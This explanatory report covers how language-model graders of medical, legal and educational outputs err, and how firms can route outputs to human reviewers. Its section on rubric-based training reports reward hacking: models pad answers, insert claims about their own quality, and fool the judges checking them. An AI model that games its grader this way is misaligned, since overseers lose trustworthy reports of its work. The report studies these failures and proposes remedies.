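MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, scored 0.73, below the general model's 0.81, and it missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. A majority vote of the six graders caught 87% of the planted errors, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The checker would raise some false alarms in practice, but it couldn't here because Ghafouri had used it to select the correct runs.

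In law, model graders seem to do better on narrower questions. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes the Polish exam on which a model grader, asked to assess the argument of a whole judgment, was far more generous than the official committee. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports better results for the much narrower task of checking a citation. The grader's flag for a wrong or invented citation matched a legal team's verdict in 91% of cases, with no false alarms. The grader classed 45.2% of 5,140 citations as references to real laws that didn't support the claim, and only 1.6% as references to laws that didn't exist, so software that checks only whether a cited law exists would catch about one bad citation in thirty.

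Missing knowledge can also make a grader too harsh. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), a grader rejected a correct statement about antibiotics because the source used a different term for a closely related condition. Listing acceptable terms in the criterion can prevent this.

Judging which omissions matter is harder. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that when graders wrongly called a medical answer incomplete, 50% to 81% of the time it was because of omissions that clinicians considered supplementary. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut this share from 77.0% to 49.9% for one grading method. But among the answers it wrongly called complete, the share where the grader had identified the omission but rated it unimportant rose by 27.3 percentage points.

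### A change of grader version

Replacing the grader can change a model's score even if its outputs stay the same. In a hypothetical set of 100 contract reviews, 60 are good. The old grader wrongly fails 15 good reviews, so it passes 45. The new one wrongly passes 15 bad reviews, so it passes 75. Both are 85% accurate, but anyone watching only the pass rate would see it rise from 45% to 75% and think the reviews had improved.

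Larger or newer models aren't reliably better graders. Yang, Hou and Yang compared Qwen3 models of increasing size and successive MiniMax releases on four sets of human-labelled answers. Only two of the 18 steps from one version to the next brought a significant gain, both from the smallest Qwen model to the next size up, and none of the nine steps between MiniMax releases did. No grader was best on all four sets.

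The warning sign is a score that jumps when the grader changes. To measure the effect, a firm can keep about 100 old outputs, regrade them with the new version, and count the verdicts that change in each direction. The firm should stay on one fixed version as long as the provider allows. When it has to switch, it should regrade the earlier outputs it wants to compare and measure the new grader's error rates against experts. The audit doesn't measure how much this helps, but regrading ensures that every score in a comparison comes from the same grader.

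The software around the grader can change scores too. Yang and colleagues let pairs of models debate their verdicts, and accuracy rose by as much as 32 percentage points. They don't attribute the gain to the debate, because the software had counted every unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Saving the raw replies would have shown whether the debate caused the gain.

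### Why panel members err together

A panel can cancel only the errors that its members don't share. Self-preference differs from grader to grader, which is why a panel reduced it so much. Graders' gaps in knowledge overlap more, so a panel helps less with them. Ghafouri's six graders together scored about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best one alone.

Kohli's panel of nine graders was equivalent to about two independent votes. Difficult items explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main dataset. Belonging to the same model family also explained little, since the average correlation between errors was 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Using only the best grader from each of the seven families reduced the panel's equivalent from 2.18 independent votes to 1.93.

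Similar training is a plausible cause of these shared errors, though the study doesn't test it. The models may also interpret the task in the same way. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and in about half of those cases they called two sentences contradictory when most people did not. They may have had a broader idea of "contradiction" than people do. A vague criterion in a professional rubric could mislead a whole panel of models in the same way, and rewording it would help more than adding a tenth model.

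More elaborate voting doesn't solve the problem. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent graders. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Taking repeated votes from one model is even less useful. In tests by Yang, Hou and Yang, Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

An expert-graded sample shows how often a panel's members make the same errors. Three independent graders with 10% error rates should all be wrong on about one criterion in a thousand. If they are all wrong on 4 in 100, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The remedy is to add a different kind of check, such as human graders or the rules that raised detection from 87% to 97% in Ghafouri's study. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as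 the nine models are worth.

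## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its grader

Developers also use graders' verdicts to train models, and a grader's flaws matter far more in training than in measurement. A flaw that affects one in fifty ordinary outputs can come to affect most of the model's outputs, because training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well before.

### Rubric scores as rewards

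In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and receives a score for each one, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code, the reward can come from an answer key or unit tests. For medical or legal answers, it can be the rubric score. A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, often 8 or 16.
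2. A model grader marks each answer against the rubric, and software adds up the points.
3. Software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

Only score differences within the group affect training, so one false credit can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a model writes four reviews of the software contract from earlier examples. Reviews 1 and 2 state the liability cap, which earns 8 points. Review 4 mentions liability but not the cap, and the grader wrongly gives it the 8 points.

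| | Correct points | Compared with average | Points with the false credit | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 8 | +2 | 8 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 8 | +2 | 8 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 5 | −1 | 5 | −3 |
| Review 4 | 3 | −3 | 11 | +3 |

Training should favour the two good reviews that state the cap, but it reinforces only the one that doesn't. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) replayed groups of answers recorded during training and found that removing a single false credit can cause this kind of reversal.

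### Why accuracy on a test is not enough

Comparing a grader with experts measures the grader's errors on a model's current outputs, but training changes those outputs. If a phrase always earns undeserved credit, the model can learn to use it in every answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader to test whether a model would learn to exploit them. Their reward included a bonus for a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or praise of the answer itself. They tried four biases on two datasets, and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, after 68 to 478 training steps. It tended to start sooner when the feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. The model scored 42.8 on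 HealthBench before training. Training on HealthBench conversations raised that score to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise.

A model can exploit a grader's flaw only if it sometimes writes answers that trigger it, and testing the grader alone doesn't show whether it does. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compared two related graders of maths answers. On hard problems, a small model exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs, but the less accurate one in only one run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors in training, cites a checklist-based grader that was less accurate than specialised scoring models on a standard test but produced better models when used in training.

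### Weak and strong graders in training

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the work. In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a detailed study that used ordinary rubrics and no planted biases. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, which language models had generated. The researchers ran each training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b.

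A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the training grader and the panel marked the model's answers to the same 300 test prompts. The study's main measure is the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = newly credited points that all three panel models reject / all newly credited points

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. If the grader newly credits criteria worth 50 points, and all three panel models reject criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

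| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Two larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern with the weak grader in medicine. Both started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

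The name "exploitation rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate also includes new credit that the grader gives to unmet criteria by mistake, even if the model exploits nothing. The strong grader's 15% to 28% may therefore be mostly ordinary error. The rate can also rise just because real improvement slows down, which leaves mistakes as a larger share of the new credit.

Other results also show that the weak grader did harm. The scores it gave kept rising until the end of training, while the panel's score for the same medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. With the weak grader, HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong grader, they reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The model trained with the weak grader still finished above its starting point on these rubric scores,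 so it lost only part of the benefit.

### Three kinds of false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain why the training grader was wrong in each of 53,447 cases of rejected credit. A smaller model then sorted the explanations into three classes of similar size. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Share | Criterion | What the review says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | States the renewal term and the notice period | "The contract renews for a year." |
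| Credit for something only implied | 34.6% | Explains why the liability cap is a risk for this customer | "The customer should negotiate the liability cap." |
| Credit for a loose match | 29.4% | States that liability for lost data is capped at one month's fees | "The contract limits the supplier's liability." |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria and stating exact facts should therefore help with strong graders as well as weak ones.

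In a clinical example from Fan and Yoon, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after having a stent fitted, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply says only that guidelines differ between regions. It gives no schedule and doesn't ask for the location it would need to provide one, yet the grader marks the criterion as met.

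To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers from training that had received credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. Some of the original credit may have been false, leaving nothing relevant to delete. Either way, whether the answer contained the required content made surprisingly little difference to the verdict.

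### When the rubric is at fault

Training can make a model worse even when the grader applies every criterion correctly, if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medicine with the strong grader. A panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

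These are the average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7.

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false statements. The rubrics may explain both changes. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell slightly. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric.

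The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because its instructions told the judges to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it works against the kind of answer that the training produced. A judge with no instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

In an invented legal example, a model learns to list every risk a software contract could contain. Its reviews nearly always mention the liability cap, the renewal clause and the price increases, so they score well. They also warn about clauses that aren't in the contract, and a customer has to read ten pages to find the three points that matter. A more careful grader would give these reviews the same high score, because the rubric has no criterion for false warnings or excessive length.

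### What expert grading would add

Every reference score in the study comes from a model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with experts, using about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The three panel models had macro F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training grader scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so the experts' verdicts give little reason to trust the panel over the strong grader when the two disagree. The weak grader scored 76.3 and 74.5. Its exploitation rate climbed while the strong grader's stayed level, although the two were only four to six points apart on this ordinary test.

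The experts had marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not by the models in the study. The panel may be less accurate on answers from a model trained for hundreds of steps to satisfy a grader. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which models trained against reasoning graders learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge checking them.

Experts could settle much of this by reviewing a random sample of newly credited criteria from early and late in training, without knowing the stage or grader for each. This would show how often the panel was right to reject credit, and whether the strong grader's 15% to 28% was mostly error. Clinicians could also compare the original and trained models' answers without a rubric. They might accept the extra length but reject an answer for one dangerous mistake, which an average rating can hide.

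### Remedies

The strong grader had the largest measured effect on false credit, and it also reduced the harm from incomplete rubrics. On the 7-point scale without a rubric, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The strong grader costs more to run, which matters when training needs millions of verdicts. Developers can also combine several graders, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does in its training reward, though any errors the graders share will remain.

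Another remedy is to vary which criteria count towards the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study from August, left out a random part of each rubric at every training step. It scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. The idea is that a stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" earns nothing when that criterion is missing, while a good answer still earns points from the others. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the scores in this table, which are for a model with 8 billion parameters.

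| | Best score during training | Average score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half left out | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half left out | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes, the largest gains from dropout late in training were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. The best scores in medicine were nearly the same with and without dropout, so it mainly slowed the later decline. Dropping near-duplicate criteria together helped further, because otherwise the remaining copy keeps rewarding the same trick. An alternative that gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than the full rubric, averaging 27.0 in medicine. Each setting was run only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

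The table also shows the value of stopping in time. Ending the ordinary science run at its best point would have given 67.5, ten points above dropout's late average. But the training grader's score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Yang, Guo and colleagues found the best points with the second, more expensive grader, which is affordable for occasional checks.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures the probability the same model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In medicine with the weak grader, stopping when the difference was smallest left the panel's score at most 0.13 points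 out of 100 below its highest, across three model sizes. Stopping at the training grader's highest score left it between 0.45 and 1.81 points below. The signal can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric it was given.

Requiring evidence catches a cruder form of cheating. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate answers by a larger model that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. They then trained it with rubric rewards on science questions. By step 600, about three-quarters of its answers contained claims about their own correctness or quality. When asked to derive a physics formula, the model once wrote only that its answer contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric, and it received full marks.

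The researchers had the same grader mark the suspicious answers again, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion. The average score for all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A software check of the quotations accounted for only about 0.02 of the drop. The average for answers from a different training method fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the researchers regraded just the 1.7% of those answers that looked suspicious, so this result doesn't show that the stricter grading is fair to good answers.

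Regrading after training shows how much of a score was false but doesn't prevent the problem. Fan and Yoon built evidence checks into the training reward. Their grader gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it, and uses only the lowest. When they removed both these checks and a limit on unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer, accuracy on difficult HealthBench conversations fell by 1.22 points and the score on a dental X-ray benchmark fell by 2.59. Both effects are small and come from single runs.

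Developers can also repair the rubric before training starts. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with rubrics from several methods, and *Rubric Armor*, the method that looks for bad answers that pass, gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On one model, a rival method won more comparisons on a general chat benchmark, 40.0% to 39.6%. *Rubric Armor* led by 33.6% to 31.9% after a correction for length, which suggests that its rubrics encouraged less padding. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, and the training requests were general rather than professional. *Checking the Checkers* reports that training with rubrics written without reference answers produced worse models, with HealthBench scores of 32.0 compared with 35.9.

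No study has compared all these remedies on the same task. A developer should probably start with a strong grader and a rubric that penalises errors and padding, then use a separate grader and occasional expert checks to decide when to stop training. Adding dropout takes little extra work, since it needs no extra verdicts.

### Tuning prompts against one grader

A law firm that never trains a model can have the same problem. Suppose it tries a new prompt for its contract reviews every week and keeps whichever version its model grader scores highest. The model doesn't change, but the firm is still selecting prompts for whatever the grader scores highly.

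Part of the apparent improvement will be luck. If 20 prompts each have a true pass rate of 70%, and the firm tests each on 50 separate reviews, the best one will typically appear to pass about 82%. Testing it on new reviews would reveal this luck, but not whether a prompt exploits the grader, because the same trick would work on those reviews too.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic prompt optimiser that exploited its grader. The grader weighted certain keywords heavily, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them, which raised the score but added nothing else. The grader agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 examples used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

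A tuned prompt can also invalidate the firm's earlier measurements of the grader's errors. Suppose 60% of the reviews are good, and the grader passes 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, so 70% pass overall. A new prompt makes the bad reviews sound more thorough, and the grader now passes 75% of them. The overall pass rate rises to 84%. If the firm corrects the new rate using the old error rates, it will conclude that 88% of the reviews are good, when the true share is still 60%.

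Copying the rubric into the prompt is another easy way to raise the score. Before any training, the medical model in Mahmoud and colleagues' study scored 0.25 with the panel when its prompt left out the criteria and 0.75 when its prompt included them. The second score is about twice the highest it reached through training. Instructions that apply to every contract, such as "state any cap on liability", belong in a prompt. But a criterion that says the cap is one month's fees gives away the answer, and the firm won't have that criterion for a new contract.

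The firm should therefore keep a set of contracts that it never uses for tuning, and a second grader from a different model family whose scores it never uses to choose prompts. If the first grader's scores rise while the second's stay flat, the firm should check the new reviews for padding, repeated phrases and claims about their own quality. Before the firm adopts a new prompt, its lawyers should compare a random sample of reviews from the old and new prompts without knowing which is which. Once the firm starts using the second grader's scores to choose prompts, it needs a new independent check.

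## Deciding which outputs a person must still check

A corrected pass rate estimates how many outputs are bad but doesn't identify them. Finding them takes a person's time, so a firm that produces thousands of outputs has to decide which ones a person should check.

### Few failures, many false alarms

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 outputs a month and 50 of them are bad. A model grader catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. It therefore flags 45 bad outputs and about 299 good ones (3% of 9,950), so only 13% of the 344 outputs that reach a reviewer are bad.

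One remedy is to run the grader twice and flag an output only if both runs fail it. How well this works depends on whether the two runs make the same mistakes.

| | Flags | Flags that are right | Bad outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 344 | 13% | 90% |
| Two runs, independent errors | 49 | 82% | 81% |
| Two runs, identical errors | 344 | 13% | 90% |

If the two runs make independent errors, both wrongly flag a good output only 0.09% of the time (0.03²), which leaves about 9 false alarms. But both catch a bad output only 81% of the time (0.9²), so missed failures roughly double, from 5 to 9 or 10. If the two runs make identical errors, the second run doesn't change the number of false alarms or missed failures.

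### MagicSchool's 21 graders

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to take up most of the analysts' attention at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. A second model re-examined 140,000 failures that the graders had reported over six months and did not confirm 94% of them.

The team changed 21 graders, each of which checks for one kind of failure. Sixteen now run three to five times and flag a response only if every run fails it. The software stops as soon as one run passes the response, so most responses still need only about one call. The team also chose a model for each grader separately and rewrote many of the rubrics to ignore minor or debatable faults. For example, the grader for excessive praise used to fail a response that contained three praising phrases. It now fails a response only if it contains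 at least five and the praise crowds out the teaching.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The number of correct flags also rose, from 24 to 43. That increase must come from the new rubrics and models, or from differences between the two audits, because requiring every repeated run to fail can only remove flags. The first audit used fixed rules to dismiss some flags, while people checked all 88 in the second. The team tuned the graders on these same cases, so they will probably do worse on new ones.

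Repeated runs seem to have helped less than the rubrics. When the team increased the number of runs from one to three on three of the graders, without changing the rubric, flags fell by only about 40%. If errors were independent, a false alarm rate of 3% would have fallen to 0.003%. The reading-level grader still uses a single run, yet its flags fell from 11.28% of cases to none.

It therefore makes sense to read a batch of false alarms and look for a common cause before paying for more runs. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, did this for a grader that checks database queries. About two-thirds of the 148 false alarms they studied came from one mistake, in which the grader called legitimate codes in the results, such as "E" and "z", invalid. Hiding the results from the grader cut the share of good queries it flagged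 from 77% to 7%, but raised the share of bad queries it missed from 14% to 60%. Any fix for false alarms should therefore be tested on bad outputs too.

### What a synthetic set can't prove

MagicSchool tested for this with 570 invented responses that contained obvious, severe failures. In one, a pupil mentions thoughts of self-harm in an essay, and the AI comments only on the writing. The final graders caught all 570. An earlier proposed safety rubric had passed a response in the set that ignored a pupil's distress, and the team rejected that rubric.

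A perfect score on this set is limited evidence that a grader is reliable. Each grader faced only 12 to 79 cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. A bigger limitation is that the team kept a case only if people and several models agreed that it was a failure, so the set leaves out failures that models find hard to recognise. It also has no borderline cases and no cases of a kind that nobody foresaw. The set can show that a grader has stopped catching obvious failures, but not how many real failures it misses.

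MagicSchool can accept that uncertainty because these graders only guide later changes to the product, while a separate system screens pupils' messages in real time. Rohlfs and colleagues say the every-run rule would be wrong for that screening.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to a person

Deferral means letting the grader decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain ones to a person. Disagreement between repeated runs is one sign of uncertainty. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen 2.5-72B, grade pupils' short science answers ten times each. They accepted a grade only if enough runs agreed, and raised the requirement from six runs to all ten. Their "trust curve" shows that accuracy rises as the model decides fewer cases. The last column of this table can be calculated from the other two.

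| Labels and runs that must agree | Answers the model grades | Accuracy on those | Wrong grades per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, six runs | 98.2% | 77.4% | 222 |
| Two labels, ten runs | 85.6% | 81.1% | 162 |
| Five labels, six runs | 92.8% | 59.3% | 378 |
| Five labels, ten runs | 54.0% | 64.1% | 194 |

Deferral did pick out hard answers. With two labels, the stricter rule sent another 126 answers per 1,000 to people, and the model had graded only about half of those correctly. But 162 wrong grades remained, and all ten runs had agreed on each of them. With five labels, people would have had to grade nearly half the answers, and 194 wrong grades would still have remained. Nagl cites a calculus exam on which people had to grade about 70% of the items to keep the results as accurate as human grading.

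Disagreement between different models can reveal errors that one model makes repeatedly. Liu and colleagues accepted a verdict on a query only if three strong models agreed, and sent the other 10.3% of cases to people. Where the models agreed, kappa with human verdicts was 0.79, compared with 0.73 when a majority of the three decided every case. Liu and colleagues note that the gain comes from leaving out the difficult cases, not from better judgment.

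The choice of models strongly affects how many cases people must check. Adding the weak grader that the firm had been using would have sent 71% of cases to people instead of 10%. When that grader disagreed with one of the stronger models, it was wrong 142 times out of 154, so nearly all of those disagreements were false alarms. Agreement can also be misleading because models share errors, as described earlier. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous verdict from ten open models is worth only about 3.5 independent votes.

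### Testing a model's stated confidence

Asking the grader how confident it is takes less compute than running it ten times. But "95% confident" is useful as a probability only if about 95% of such verdicts are right, and often they aren't. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026), a model predicted how various dice would fall from descriptions of them, and its stated confidence did not consistently track its error. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents' stated confidence was consistently too high, though it still helped to rank tasks by how likely the agent was to succeed. Reviewers can use confidence scores like these to decide which outputs to check first, but not to decide when it is safe to stop checking.

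An average can also hide large errors in confidence. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and let them act or hand the case to a person. They inferred each model's implied estimate of its own accuracy from how often it handed cases over. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some online comments.

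A firm can test an autograder's stated confidence by grouping its verdicts by confidence level and type of document, then having experts grade a random sample from each group. If 12 of 100 sampled verdicts in a group marked "95% confident" are wrong, the firm should use an error rate of 12% for that group instead of the 5% implied by the label.

### A rule for routing outputs

Reviewing an output is worthwhile if

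probability that it is bad × cost of a miss > cost of a review

A miss is a bad output that nobody catches. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive an equivalent rule, which is to escalate when the probability of being right is below 1 − (review cost / error cost). If a lawyer's review costs $50 and a miss costs $5,000, the lawyer should read any output with more than a 1% chance of being bad. This assumes the lawyer always spots the problem. If the lawyer spots only 80% of problems, each review is worth less and the threshold rises to 1.25%.

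These are the costs of five policies for the 10,000 outputs, assuming that reviewers make no mistakes and that the grader's two runs have independent errors.

| What people read | Reviews | Bad outputs missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | $250,000 |
| Outputs that both runs fail | 49 | 9.5 | $50,000 |
| Outputs that a single run fails | 344 | 5 | $42,200 |
| Outputs that either run fails | 638 | 0.5 | $34,400 |
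| Everything | 10,000 | 0 | $500,000 |

Reviewing every output that either run fails is the cheapest policy, even though it raises the most false alarms. About 12 in every 13 of its reviews find no error, but the reviews still cost less in total than the misses they prevent. If a miss cost only $500, reviewing just the outputs that both runs fail would be cheapest. A high share of correct flags is therefore a sensible goal when reviewers' time is the main constraint, as at MagicSchool, but not when misses are very expensive. The either-run policy also loses its advantage if the two runs make identical errors.

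Some misses are so costly that people should read every output. After a single run, about 0.05% of the passed outputs are bad. At $50 a review, reading all of them pays off only if a miss costs more than about $97,000, which is plausible for a dangerous medical reply but not for a clumsy summary. Costs vary within one firm too, so a contract worth millions should have a lower threshold for review than a routine one.

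Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should apply the rule for which outputs a person checks. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as escalating, it made the better choice by that measure 63.9% of the time, barely more than the 62.0% without that information. When they also turned on the model's reasoning, the figure rose to 78.8%.

Some outputs should go to a person even when the grader is confident. For exams, Nagl lists answers that take an approach the rubric didn't foresee, answers that contradict themselves, criteria the grader couldn't apply, quotations from the grader that software can't find in the answer, and grades near the pass mark. Most of these also apply to contract reviews and clinical replies.

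### Auditing what the grader passed

A person who reviews only flagged outputs will never find the errors the grader missed, so they also have to read a random sample of the outputs it passed. Flagged outputs alone also give a misleading measure of the grader's performance. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the weak query grader had a kappa of 0.04 on cases drawn mainly from its flags, but 0.42 on a random sample.

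Random audits often miss rare failures. In the example, 5 of the 9,656 passed outputs are bad, and a sample of 300 would contain none of them 86% of the time. Even if the grader passed everything, only 0.5% of the passes would be bad, and a sample of 300 would still contain none 22% of the time. Finding no failures among 300 shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

The firm therefore also needs a fixed set of outputs known to be bad, which it can run through the grader every week to check that the grader still catches them. A grader that had stopped working would fail this test at once. The random audits can turn up kinds of failure that nobody thought to include, and the firm should add each new kind to the fixed set.

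Teams should repeat both checks and regrade some old outputs whenever the grader's model, prompt or rubric changes. At MagicSchool, a supplier's upgrade cut the pass rate on factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent considerable time establishing that the responses had not got worse. Smaller shifts are harder to notice. Nagl cites research in which model updates changed a grader's severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Teams should also run new audits when the model that writes the outputs changes, because it may fail in new ways and the routing rule depends on how often it fails.

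### Keeping reviewers from merely approving

In the example, a reviewer who dismisses every flag without reading is right 87% of the time, and one who approves every passed output is right 99.95% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether reviewers are reading, and a long run of false alarms gives them good reason to stop reading.

Planted failures are a better test of reviewers. Exam boards mix in scripts with known scores to detect graders who are becoming harsher or more lenient. A firm can do the same with bad outputs, as long as it removes them before they reach a client. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, reviews prevent only about 60% of the misses the firm expected them to prevent, and it can use that figure in the routing rule.

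Seeing the grader's verdict can also sway a careful reviewer, as the crowdworker experiment described earlier suggests. Nagl reports that second examiners are drawn towards a grade they have already seen. If the queue contains only flagged outputs, reviewers can infer the verdict even when it is hidden. Mixing in the random audit sample, which someone has to read anyway, solves this.

The design of the review form also matters, because busy reviewers will agree with the grader if agreeing takes one click and overruling it requires a written explanation. The form should ask reviewers for the passage that supports their decision, whether they accept or reject the output, before it shows them the grader's verdict. Reviewers also need enough time and the authority to stop an output. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has shown how well they work against a grader that gives wrong verdicts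 with high confidence. Nagl says this still has to be tested for law exams.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some graders. Most of these duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law from July 2026, postponed them.

| Field | Systems that count as high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Systems for recruiting or selecting people | 2 December 2027 |
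| Examinations | Systems for evaluating what students have learned | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | AI that is a device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The rules that apply to a grader depend on how it is used. Under the EU AI Act, a grader that checks contract reviews before they go to a client is probably not high-risk. The same grader would be high-risk if it scored test memos from job applicants, because the European Commission's *Employment* page lists candidate-ranking tools as high-risk. The Commission also says that a system doesn't qualify for the Act's exceptions if its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. In medicine, a grader that scores chart summaries for research isn't automatically part of a medical device.

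*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, overrule its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this duty falls unevenly on providers and the organisations that use their systems, and that it will be hard to enforce. A provider might satisfy it with an on-screen warning that doesn't change how people review outputs.

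The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor how the system works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. They must tell job applicants and exam candidates that such a system is being used on them, and employers must tell workers beforehand. The logs might not show what the reviewer did, so Nagl recommends recording the rubric and model versions, the grader's original proposal, and every change a person makes, with the reason.

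For a system in use before these dates, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

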